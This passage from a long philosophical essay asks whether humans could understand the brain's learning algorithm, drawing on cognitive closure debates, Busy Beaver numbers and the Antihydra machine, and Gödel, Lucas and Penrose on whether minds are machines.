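Chomsky's comparison with wings supports the first three steps. The fourth needs further argument, because people might be able to reach the same truth with different ideas, just as they fly without growing wings. The fifth does not follow from the others, because even if some things are beyond human understanding, it takes a separate argument to show that a particular thing is one of them. McGinn at least tried to give such an argument for consciousness, but nobody has given one for the learning algorithm.

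### Hypotheses that a mind cannot form

TAG, the commenter who told Byrnes that no amount of evidence would lead a chimpanzee to general relativity, also argued that people can't notice that they don't understand something unless they can conceive of it. A basic gap in their thinking might therefore be as invisible to them as the blind spot in each eye. TAG added that even Solomonoff's prior covers only hypotheses that someone could write as a program, and nobody knows whether that includes everything.

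The prime-number maze shows how this could happen. Suppose a learner can consider only rules such as "always turn left", "turn right at every odd branch" and "turn right at every third branch". Evidence can change which of these rules the learner prefers, but can never lead it to the primes. Because primes become rarer, "always turn left" works better the longer the maze is. It gives the right turn at 75 of the first 100 branches, at 83 per cent of the first 1,000 and at 92 per cent of the first million. A learner using this rule might well decide that it had almost mastered the maze and that the remaining errors were bad luck.

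The learner's errors never stop, however, so it has a clue that something is missing even though it can't tell what. People discovered their blind spots in a similar way. In the 1660s the physicist Edme Mariotte found that a small object disappears when its image falls on a certain part of the eye. TAG is right that Byrnes has not ruled out ideas that humans can't form. But if such an idea affected what people observe, they would have some chance of noticing that their explanations kept failing.

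The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that closure, if it exists, should look quite different from our puzzlement about the mind. He pointed out in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that a monkey is not baffled by electrons, since it understands neither the questions about them nor the answers. People understand questions about consciousness and free will, at least well enough to know what puzzles them. Dennett asked for a clear example of a creature that can be baffled by a question but could not be helped by the true answer.

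McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind could notice that a heated gas presses harder on its container and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. The example shows that a mind could ask a question without being able to conceive the answer, but Dennett wanted a real case. TAG's point also seems to conflict with McGinn's. If people could not notice a basic gap in their thinking, their bafflement about consciousness would be weak evidence of such a gap there.

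Dennett also argued from language. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and the best explanation of free will that fits into 500 pages is one of the possible books of short English sentences. He saw no reason why people who can understand the sentences couldn't understand the book. But a reader can follow the grammar of "every compact Hausdorff space is normal" without knowing what it means. Dennett could reply that a longer book would define the terms, and students do learn topology, the branch of mathematics that sentence comes from, in this way. His argument then works only if words people already understand can define every concept they might need, which believers in closure deny.

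By Dennett's test, learning looks even less closed to human understanding than consciousness does. People can ask how a brain learns, and they can already fully explain how some very simple systems learn.

### Tools, colleagues and universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans can understand anything that any other mind could. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". One of his reasons is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. He argues that a cleverer mind could therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can build machines to supply both.

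Chomsky replies that something can be infinite and still have limits. There are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is Greek. Similarly, people might go on finding better explanations forever without reaching certain truths. This answers the simple argument that human progress has no end, but not Deutsch's argument from computing, which is that all sufficiently flexible computers can do the same things.

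A better objection to the argument from computing is that people can follow a procedure without understanding it. With enough paper and time, a clerk could work through every calculation in a large language model and produce its answer to a question about topology without learning any topology. Deutsch would say that understanding is a kind of computation, so a human brain could in principle carry it out. But the clerk is only computing one small step after another. To understand topology, she would have to turn the calculations into ideas she can think with, and Deutsch's theorem about computers does not guarantee that a human brain can always do this.

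Vlerick makes a more modest argument in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014). He says that pessimists mistake limits on how we represent things for limits on what we can represent. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem can work out that if its sides are 1 metre long, its opposite corners are √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 metres apart. He also says that pessimists judge what people can understand by what an unaided brain can do.

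Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that people can combine aids to thinking without limit. Human eyes can't see X-rays, for example, but people have built instruments that detect them, as Boudry says in *Human intelligence*, an article in The Conversation. Writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in a similar way, and colleagues can divide up work that would be too much for one person. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares something a mystery should have to show that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to solving it.

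That is hard to show, because nobody could check every possible combination. Optimists can't show that some combination will always work, either, and Vlerick and Boudry admit that they have not proved that the human mind can understand everything. Tools do extend what people can detect and calculate, and Chomsky had already accepted that instruments can sometimes match what bees do by instinct. It is less clear that tools always extend what people can understand. A satellite navigation system, for example, helps a lost driver whether or not she understands how it works.

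David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that tools such as language and mathematics let people think in new ways. Wolpert (2022) calls language perhaps the most important aid to thought that people have developed, but also "horribly limited". Human mathematics may be limited too, because people express it in language. If so, each new tool may only let people do more of the kinds of thinking they could already do. A notice from the Santa Fe Institute quotes his example of his dog, which can fetch a ball but presumably can't imagine that its food comes in a can made from processed rocks. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question, and Wolpert asks whether there might be something as far beyond us as questions are beyond the paramecium. He doesn't rely on Gödel's theorem or similar results, because people can at least state those limits.

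Nobody can give an example of something that humans can't imagine, which makes Wolpert's suggestion hard to test. According to the Santa Fe Institute's notice, he thinks we might get past such limits through contact with an alien intelligence or with a very powerful computer that could investigate what its makers could not comprehend. Either might provide evidence of a limit, but people might still not understand what the aliens or the computer told them.

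Wolpert gives us a reason to be modest about reality as a whole, but his argument has less force against a question that people have already asked. People can ask how a brain learns, unlike the paramecium, which can't conceive of the question it is missing. They might still be missing a more important question about learning, and if Wolpert is right, they would have no way to say what it was.

### The saying about simple brains

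According to a popular saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The usual source is George Pugh's 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, which credits the remark to his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh. The economist Friedrich Hayek had published a more careful version in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He argued that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects, so a brain can never fully explain its own operations. But he thought people could explain the principle on which it works.

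The saying is nearly right about an adult brain's complete wiring. By Zador's figures, it takes about 37 bits to record where one connection leads. That is probably more than a single connection can store, so a brain could not hold a list of all its own connections. In the Scientific American article *Is Science Infinite*, John Horgan quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who similarly suggests that brains and machines may never know everything about themselves.

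People can understand something without knowing everything about it, however, and the instructions for growing a brain are much shorter than a list of its connections. The saying would count against Byrnes only if the learning algorithm were roughly as complicated as the brain that runs it, and the size of the genome is good evidence that it is not.

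## How unsolved mathematics compares with an unknown learning algorithm

Kaarel compares thinking with mathematics as a whole. Byrnes is looking for one algorithm, so his search is more like a mathematician's attempt to settle a single open conjecture. Byrnes and the mathematician differ in what they know at the start and how they can check an answer.

### Looking for something that exists

A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture may be looking for a proof that doesn't exist, because the conjecture may be false or the accepted axioms may neither prove nor refute it. Researchers studying how the brain learns know that some physical process produces learning, because children learn, though Kaarel doubts that this process should be called one fixed algorithm. Mathematicians also can't examine a proof before someone finds it, whereas neuroscientists already have billions of working brains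 to study. They can record from brains and, in animals, switch parts off and see what fails.

But an answer can exist and still be out of reach. Chess has finitely many positions, so either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw, but nobody knows which. A working brain shows that there is something to specify, but not that anyone could explain why a system built to that specification learns.

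### Checking an answer

Mathematicians check a proof line by line, and one bad step can invalidate it. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, a referee found a gap, and the theorem remained unproved until Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way around it the next year. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but it is still unproved, because a single larger exception would make it false.

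Researchers can test an account of the brain only by using it to make predictions or by building something that works the same way. Neither method gives certainty, but researchers don't need it. A learning algorithm that had succeeded 4 × 10¹⁸ times would satisfy anyone, even if it failed the next time. Byrnes expects many versions of the algorithm to work, so a researcher who got some details wrong might still build a machine that learns.

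Mathematicians have the advantage of knowing when they have solved a problem. A machine that learned as a child does would show that its algorithm is good enough for learning, but the brain might still use a different one.

### "Humdrum" limits and speed

In both searches, the answer may be too much for one person to take in. For example, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a computer-checked proof of that conjecture about prime numbers is 17 million lines long. Byrnes describes limits of this kind, such as having too few neurons, as "humdrum reasons" why some mathematics might stay beyond humans.

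Formal proof supports Byrnes, because a person who can check one step can check any other. Humans can therefore do the kind of checking that any provable theorem requires, although some theorems may have only proofs that are far too long for people to finish checking. This supports only part of Byrnes's claim, because seeing why a theorem is true is harder than checking its proof.

Kaarel replies that blind search for proofs also has only "humdrum" limits, so it is better to ask how quickly a system can prove things. He is right that speed matters, since an explanation of learning that took people 10¹⁰⁰ years to find would be useless. But this does not refute Byrnes's claim that the brain's algorithm can discover good methods as well as theorems. People have discovered enough of both to do vastly better than blind search. Still, humdrum limits can be severe, because too little time or memory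 can keep a theorem out of reach as completely as a missing concept could.

### How long the shortest proof can be

Suppose a computer could calculate, for any n, a number B(n) such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most B(n) symbols. The computer could then determine whether any given statement was provable. It would count the statement's symbols, calculate B(n), and check whether any string of up to B(n) symbols was a proof. There are only finitely many such strings, so the search would end, and if it found no proof, the statement would be unprovable.

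In any system that contains basic arithmetic, this procedure would solve the halting problem. If a program eventually stops, a step-by-step record of its run proves that it stops. If it never stops, the statement that it stops is false, so a system that proves no false statements of this kind contains no proof of it. The procedure could therefore determine whether any program stops by checking whether that statement is provable. No algorithm can do this for every program, so the formula B(n) cannot exist. For any computable limit, such as 10ⁿ symbols for a statement of n symbols, some theorem's shortest proof is longer.

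One example, constructed by Gödel's method, is the statement "This statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, that proof would also show the statement to be false, and the system would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, the statement is true. It can also be proved in the system by checking every shorter string in turn, but any proof must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

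Yet the last paragraph gave a short argument that the statement is true. The argument was short because it assumed that the system is consistent, which the system cannot prove about itself. A new assumption can therefore replace an impossibly long proof with a few sentences. Mathematicians could add this assumption as an axiom, but the same result about proof lengths would apply to the enlarged system, so no single axiom makes every proof manageable.

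The length of a known proof is also a poor guide to how long a proof has to be. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are checking a rival draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At 900 pages, the draft is far shorter than 17 million lines.

So Byrnes is right about the cause of these limits, but "humdrum" understates them. Someone who cannot finish a proof may lack only time and memory, but no general method can calculate how much more of either would be enough for theorems of a given length. The same is true for computers and any other mind that has to find proofs, so the result does not show that humans are especially badly equipped.

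The result also applies to proofs about short learning algorithms. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that a certain program will learn any language a child could learn. Even if the program and the claim are both short, their length sets no computable limit on the length of the proof.

### The fifth Busy Beaver number

Very small programs show what this means in practice. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. It is always in one of a finite number of states. For each state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before stopping, if it starts on a tape of zeros. This number is S(n), one of the Busy Beaver numbers. No algorithm can calculate S(n) for every n. An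 n-state machine that starts from this tape and is still running after S(n) steps will never stop, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Mathematicians can still work out individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value 20 years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The next year, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

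*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved the value in 2024. The researchers had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. They could show that a machine stops by running it, but they needed a proof to show that one never does. They usually looked for a set of situations that includes the starting one and that no step can lead out of. If the machine doesn't stop in any of those situations, it never stops. The same reasoning shows that a chess bishop on a white square can never reach a black one.

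Programs based mostly on this idea dealt with all but 13 of the machines, which each needed a separate proof. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. A program called Coq then checked the whole argument. To check the result, anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that states the result and the definitions it uses.

The proof also shows how large the differences in speed that Kaarel has in mind can be. It has more than 27,000 lines, and the collaboration took about two years. Even if each line had only ten characters, a blind search using 50 symbols would have to go through at least 10^450,000 strings to reach it.

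People can follow the reasoning behind each method, but the machines that never stop don't all keep going for the same reason. An account of learning might be similar, with a few general ideas that cover most cases and a list of exceptions. People could divide such an explanation among themselves and check it, but it wouldn't be the simple core that Byrnes expects.

More neurons would not be enough to establish every Busy Beaver number. As Blanchard and colleagues explain, researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches through the proofs in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF could prove the value of S(748), it could prove that this machine never stops, and therefore that ZF is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, nobody can establish the value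 of S(748) from its axioms, even though that value is a definite whole number. Mathematicians would need new axioms and a reason to believe them, so this limit is not humdrum, although it applies to any mind that relies on ZF.

### Antihydra

Nobody knows S(6), partly because of a six-state machine called Antihydra, whose odd behaviour a contributor known as mxdys reported in June 2024. Each of the machine's 12 combinations of state and symbol has 25 possible entries, so about 56 bits are enough to specify all of it. The human genome can store about 100 million times as much information.

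People have worked out what Antihydra does. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a proof that the machine in effect carries out a simple calculation. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303 and so on. A counter starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one. The machine stops if the counter ever reaches −1, which requires more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Seven of the ten numbers above are even and three are odd, so the counter then stands at 11.

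Nobody has proved whether the counter will ever reach −1. If odd and even numbers came up at random with equal probability, the counter would rise by half a unit per step on average. Let P(n) be the chance of ever reaching −1 from n. The next step would lead to n − 1 or n + 2 with equal probability, so P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2). The solution is P(n) = rⁿ⁺¹, where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The chance of reaching −1 is therefore 62 per cent at the start and 0.3 per cent after the first ten numbers. Computers have followed the sequence for 2³⁸ steps, about 275 billion, and the counter has passed 2³⁷. Under the same random assumption, the chance of reaching −1 from there has more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point.

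Busy Beaver researchers say that Antihydra "probviously" runs forever, using the mathematician John Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". But the numbers are not random, since each one determines the next. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine is certain to stop when it provably never does. Settling the question would require a proof about how often numbers of this kind are odd, and number theorists have few tools for this. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number by three times itself plus one. ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics, still lists the conjecture as open, and BusyBeaverWiki still marked Antihydra as unsolved in late October 2026.

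Whether another six-state machine stops depends on a rule about pairs of numbers. The rule starts from (1, 2) and replaces (a, b) with (a − b, 4b + 2) if a ≥ b, and with (2a + 1, b − a) otherwise. The next pairs are (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4) and (1, 18). The machine stops if the two numbers are ever equal, and nobody knows whether they will be. BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR* notes that Amir Ben-Amram had proved by 2015 that similar rules with more variables or more cases can imitate any computer. No single method can therefore answer every question of this sort.

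A simple description of a machine may therefore not be enough to predict what it will eventually do. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) that an AI system found and proved compact rules for 11 more six-state machines, but that it is still unknown whether they stop.

People understand how Antihydra works. They can explain why its table of rules produces the sequence, and they can work out what it would do for a while from a different starting number. But they haven't proved whether its run ever ends. Similarly, researchers who knew the brain's learning algorithm might be able to explain how each experience changes the connections between neurons, yet be unable to prove whether a learner will ever reach a particular idea.

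Antihydra may eventually be solved. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, a list of machines for which hard mathematical problems determine whether they stop, includes one that James Randels described in 1965. It would stop only if Fermat's last theorem were false, so its behavior was unknown until Wiles proved the theorem. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), but they joke that they are following a tradition of saying this about earlier values.

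### Machines that are famous for being difficult

Someone who agrees with Byrnes could object that Antihydra is a biased example. Researchers have about 33 billion six-state machines to consider, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* has a list from 30 October 2026 on which 1,303 remained undecided, or about one in 25 million. Antihydra is well known because it is one of them. The machines left undecided also tend to be harder as the work goes on. For machines with two states and five symbols, BusyBeaverWiki reports that AI-assisted proofs recently settled 22 cases, but not Antihydra's close relative Hydra. Evolution kept the brain's learning algorithm because it helped animals in many different surroundings, not because it was hard to analyse.

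This is a good reason to expect a general explanation of why the algorithm works. If its success depended on a coincidence, it would probably fail when the surroundings changed. The one-weight learner with a step of 0.1 settles on the right answer if it repeatedly receives the same value of x, which can be any nonzero number between about −4.4 and 4.4. Each update shrinks the error, which explains why the learner succeeds for all these values.

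In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The circuit depended partly on components that had no wired path to the output, and Thompson could not fully explain how it worked. But he had evolved it on only one part of one chip, and it worked less well on another part. Natural selection tests a learning algorithm in millions of different brains and places, so it should remove many tricks this fragile.

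The objection is also right that a theory of learning does not have to answer the kind of question that makes Antihydra hard. It would be enough to know what learners usually do, without proving what a learner would do if it ran forever. People already know what Antihydra usually does. They expect its counter to rise by about half a unit per step, and 275 billion steps have matched that expectation, so Antihydra is fairly well understood by the standards of natural science.

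The machines that researchers can easily classify are not a fair sample either. Some of them only move right along the tape forever. Most small machines are easy to analyse, but a learning algorithm has to do something much more complicated, so they are weak evidence about how hard it would be to analyse. Hard questions can evidently arise in very small programs without anyone intending them to. BusyBeaverWiki lists Antihydra among the machines that people discovered "in the wild", rather than those they constructed to represent a known problem.

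An algorithm can also work in many settings without one short explanation. Evolution would keep an algorithm that worked for a different reason in each of a thousand settings, because it would be just as useful to the animal as one with a simple explanation, but it would be much harder for a scientist to understand.

Learning may also be harder than Antihydra to predict on average. A coin-toss model describes Antihydra well because its odd and even numbers show no pattern that anyone has found. A learner is useful because it picks up patterns, and what it does next depends on the ones it has already learned. A researcher would need to know its algorithm and a good deal about the world it learns from to predict even its usual behaviour.

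## Whether a mind can know its own program

Someone may eventually prove whether Antihydra stops, but other problems of this kind may be impossible for any person to solve, whatever axioms people think of adding. In a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, Kurt Gödel argued that such problems must exist if the human mind is a machine.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel concluded that either the human mind, even in pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, or both. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if no proof a human mind could conceive would settle it. Philosophers call this conclusion Gödel's disjunction. Gödel was usually cautious about his claims, but he called this one a "mathematically established fact", as Peter Koellner notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized,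 I* (2018).

The argument compares minds with machines only by the mathematics they can prove. The machine is an algorithm that produces statements one after another, as a computer would if it worked through every proof in a formal system. The mind is that of an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and never proves anything false.

Suppose some machine produces exactly the statements this mathematician can prove. These statements are all true, so the machine is consistent, and logicians can express its consistency as a statement about whole numbers. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine can't produce this statement. It can't produce the statement's negation either, because the negation is false. The mathematician can therefore neither prove nor refute the statement, which makes it an absolutely unsolvable problem. If there are no such problems, no machine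 produces exactly the statements she can prove.

Gödel believed that no machine matches the human mind and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. He thought both halves of the disjunction counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it also surpasses the brain, which he took to be a finite machine, and he thought this led to some form of vitalism. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, he thought mathematics could not be a human invention, because creators must know everything about what they create. Chess is a counterexample, since people invented its rules and still don't know whether White can force a win.

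Gödel also wrote that if a machine did match the human mind, the mind would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and people would mistake this inability for boundlessness. Kaarel's impression that thinking never runs out could be such a mistake, but his claim that mathematics is inexhaustible does not require the mind to surpass every machine, because a machine could also work forever on an endless subject. Gödel's warning applies better to people who notice that they can always go beyond a given set of axioms and conclude that no program could describe them.

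### Proving that a program is one's own

The lecture also contains an argument about self-knowledge. Suppose Clara is an idealised mathematician and M is a machine. She can prove that M produces exactly the arithmetic she can prove, and that everything it produces is true. A contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Since "0 = 1" is false, M never produces it. Clara can prove this, because she can prove that everything M produces is true.
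2. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including "0 = 1". So Clara can prove that M is consistent.
3. M is in fact consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem it can't produce the statement that it is.
4. Clara can therefore prove an arithmetical statement that M can't produce, so M does not match her.

Clara therefore can't prove both things about any machine. A machine may still match her, but if M does, she can't prove that everything it produces is true. Koellner quotes a later conversation in which Gödel similarly told the logician Hao Wang that if some computer were equivalent to human mathematical intuition, people would either not know its exact specification or not know that it works correctly.

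This limit differs from McGinn's cognitive closure because Clara understands the statement she can't prove. She may even suspect that it is true.

### Lucas and Penrose

Mathematicians often go beyond a particular system. Most are convinced that the usual axioms of arithmetic are true, and conclude that they are consistent, although this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. A stronger system with axioms about sets of numbers can prove it, a still stronger one can prove that system consistent, and so on. This does not establish that a mind can always go one step further than any machine.

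The philosopher John Lucas drew this conclusion in a 1959 talk, published in 1961. He argued that for every consistent machine capable of arithmetic, there is a truth that the machine can't produce but a mind can. He imagined a contest in which an opponent offers a machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas finds a truth that it can't produce. The opponent can then offer an improved machine, but Lucas thought he could always find another such truth. Nagel and Newman had already suggested, in *Concluding Reflections*, that the brain follows far more powerful rules than any machine then conceived, though they allowed that it might have limits of its own.

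The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by any algorithm they could know to be sound. In a summary of the first book, Penrose suggests that physical laws may allow processes that no computer can properly simulate, probably in the poorly understood area between quantum and classical physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that he also thinks consciousness must arise from quantum processes. If Penrose is right, no learning algorithm, however long, could fully account for mathematical thinking, so Byrnes is looking for something that doesn't exist. People might still come to understand thinking, but they would need new physics first.

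Lucas's argument has a gap at the second of the four steps. To know that M's missing statement is true, Clara has to know that M is consistent, which can be very hard to find out. Suppose M uses the usual axioms of arithmetic and also takes Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom. If the conjecture is true, so are all of M's axioms, and M is consistent. If it is false, a finite calculation would reveal an exception. M would then prove the conjecture false while also assuming it, and so would be inconsistent. Nobody can therefore know whether M is consistent without settling the conjecture. Koellner makes this point with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote.

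To win every round, Lucas would have to settle every problem of this kind, including Antihydra. No algorithm can do that, so if he assumes a mind can, he assumes from the start that minds are not machines. He could instead declare every machine consistent without checking, but some machines are inconsistent, and a finite calculation would prove it. He could then prove both that such a machine is consistent and that it isn't. In *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, Stanisław Krajewski similarly objects that Lucas's argument begs the question and even implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

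### Benacerraf's reply

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf tried to construct the best version of Lucas's argument, which took 20 steps and three assumptions about a machine. The first is that Clara can prove the machine includes basic arithmetic. The second is that she can prove that everything it produces is something she could prove herself. The third is that the machine can produce everything she can prove. These assumptions lead to a contradiction, so at least one must be false. Lucas rejects the third, but Benacerraf points out that one of the others could be false instead. He concludes that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

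Clara still couldn't prove the first two things about her own program if someone handed her a copy and told her it was someone else's. To construct the statement a machine can't produce, she needs to know its program, and watching what it prints isn't enough. Likewise, a person who knows only the conclusions her own mind reaches can't construct the statement it can't produce.

Benacerraf also doubts that Lucas's contest would prove anything even if Lucas kept winning. The opponent is human and may be able to design only fairly simple machines, so Lucas could defeat all of those and still be a more complicated machine himself. In *Satan stultified*, his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas accepts that his argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

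One person concluded from Benacerraf's explanation of his result that psychology as we know it must be impossible. Benacerraf did not take sides. The conclusion would follow only if psychologists had to prove their theories as mathematicians prove theorems, or if psychology were about everything a person could ever prove.

### What is consistent with what

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt turned these arguments into exact questions by writing down axioms for what an idealised mathematician can prove. Under the axioms he used, Clara can prove every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows logically from what she can prove. Whatever she can prove is true, and if she can prove something, she can prove that she can prove it. Koellner discusses three claims in a system that combines these axioms with axioms for arithmetic and truth.

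| Claim | Consistent with the axioms? | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches Clara | Yes | Reinhardt |
| Clara can prove that some machine matches her | Yes | Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that Clara can prove matches her | No | Reinhardt |

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. A lottery organiser may know that some ticket will win without knowing which one. In the same way, Clara could prove that she is a machine without being able to prove which one. Reinhardt conjectured that this was possible, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. His difficult proof used sophisticated results about infinite ordinal numbers, as Samuel Alexander explains in *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013).

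Gödel's disjunction also follows from these axioms, so in this setting he was right to call it established. Koellner thinks the axioms include everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. If they do, those assumptions are consistent with the mind being a machine, so no argument from them can show that it isn't. The mind might still not be a machine, but proving that would require further assumptions.

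Clara can know her exact program if she gives up knowing that everything she proves is true. Alexander, in *A machine that knows its own code* (2013), constructs a machine that can prove which program it runs. This is not paradoxical, because a program can contain its own complete text. Everything the machine proves is true, but it can't prove this in general, so the four steps, which start from that premise, don't apply to it. Carlson's machine can prove that it is truthful but not which machine it is. These two results match the alternatives that Gödel described to Wang.

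Alexander also describes ordered families of machines in which each machine can prove the exact programs of all the others and the truthfulness of those below it. A mind might therefore be unable to prove something about itself that a mind with stronger axioms could prove about it.

Two mathematicians of this kind can't avoid the limit by vouching for each other. Suppose Clara and David each match a machine, and each can prove that everything the other's machine produces is true. David can then prove that Clara's machine is consistent, so his machine produces that statement. Clara can run his machine until it produces the statement. Since she can prove that everything his machine produces is true, she has proved her own machine consistent, which is impossible. The same limit applies to the whole mathematical community, treated as a single idealised mathematician.

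### Penrose's second argument

Penrose gave another argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), calls it much more interesting and novel than the first. Clara supposes that she is M and reasons from there, so she doesn't have to study M and prove it sound. She is sure that she proves only truths, so if she is M, then M proves only truths. The same is true of a slightly larger system, formed by adding to M the statement that she is M and everything that follows from it. She concludes that this system is consistent. But it is supposed to include everything she can conclude from the supposition, and it can't prove its own consistency. So she can't be M, or any other machine.

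The weak point is Clara's confidence that she proves only truths. Consider the sentence "Clara cannot prove this sentence." If she could prove it, it would be true, and then she couldn't prove it. So she can't prove it, which means the sentence is true. But Clara can follow this reasoning too, and by doing so she proves the sentence. This contradiction arises without assuming that Clara is a machine. Benacerraf presents a version of it in an appendix and admits that it casts doubt on his own conclusions as well as Lucas's.

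Reinhardt's axioms avoid the paradox by restricting how sentences can refer to what Clara can prove, so that no sentence can refer to its own provability. Penrose's second argument seems to need fewer restrictions. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Stewart Shapiro says the argument appears to use an unrestricted idea of truth, which would make its premises inconsistent. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Johannes Stern shows that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Stern does find a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

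Gödel expected that resolving paradoxes of this kind would lead to "a clear proof that mind is not machine". In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner examines Penrose's argument in a system that permits more self-reference, and Gödel's disjunction is provable there too. Attempts to resolve the paradoxes have not yet produced a generally accepted proof that the mind is not a machine.

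### Real mathematicians

All these arguments assume that Clara never proves anything false. Lucas thought people must assume their own consistency to think at all. But in 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published axioms intended as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. Frege had been wrong about his own axioms, yet he could still think. An inconsistent formal system can prove every statement, but a person with contradictory beliefs does not believe everything. Defenders of the argument can say that Clara represents people after they have corrected their mistakes, but nobody knows whether people would ever finish correcting them.

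Clara also differs from real people in other ways. Koellner points out that most truths of logic contain more symbols than the universe has particles, so no one could read them, yet under the axioms Clara knows them all. Benacerraf notes that any actual person's output is finite. A machine could store a real mathematician's lifetime of proofs in a list, so Gödel's theorem cannot show that the mathematician's output surpasses every machine's. To get any result, one has to ask what the mathematician could have proved if she had lived forever and never become tired or confused, and her actual life may not determine an answer.

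Koellner grants these idealisations only to give Lucas and Penrose every advantage, and is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Arnon Avron (2020) lists several critics of Gödel's disjunction itself. He also considers different versions of its first half and finds that no two are really equivalent.

### Proof and experiment

Even if one accepts the idealised mathematician, the argument limits only what she can prove. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, points out that someone who can't prove with mathematical certainty that she is a particular machine may still have very good evidence that she is. He says Gödel made essentially the same point in 1951.

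Suppose neuroscientists mapped Clara's brain, worked out a program from it, and found that the program correctly predicted which problems she would solve in thousands of tests. She would have strong evidence that the program matched her and, if she trusted her own proofs, that it was consistent. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because she would not have proved that the program was consistent. If she then adopted its consistency as a new axiom, she could prove something the program could not. The program would still correctly describe what she could prove before she read the results. This is a precise example of Kaarel's point that people change how they think by studying it.

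A learning algorithm also differs from M. M produces all the arithmetic a mathematician can prove, and what she can prove depends on what she has learned as well as on how she learns. If Clara adopts a new axiom because of an experiment, M no longer matches what she can prove, but her learning algorithm may not have changed.

People also learn things that are false. Presumably much the same learning algorithm led Frege to his inconsistent axioms and Russell to the contradiction in them. To explain why the algorithm works, researchers have to explain why it usually improves a learner's predictions and choices. They don't have to prove that it never produces a false belief, which is impossible regardless of Gödel's theorem because it sometimes does produce one. The explanation of the one-weight learner is of this kind, since it covers the program's failures as well as its successes.

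People might not be able to discover their learning algorithm by introspection. Calude, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that a finite system can contain a complete description of itself if someone outside supplies it, but in general can't work it out by inspecting itself. Part of the reason is that no algorithm can always infer a rule from the behaviour that rule produces. But neuroscientists can study other people's brains as well as their behaviour, and what they find is likely to apply to their own brains.

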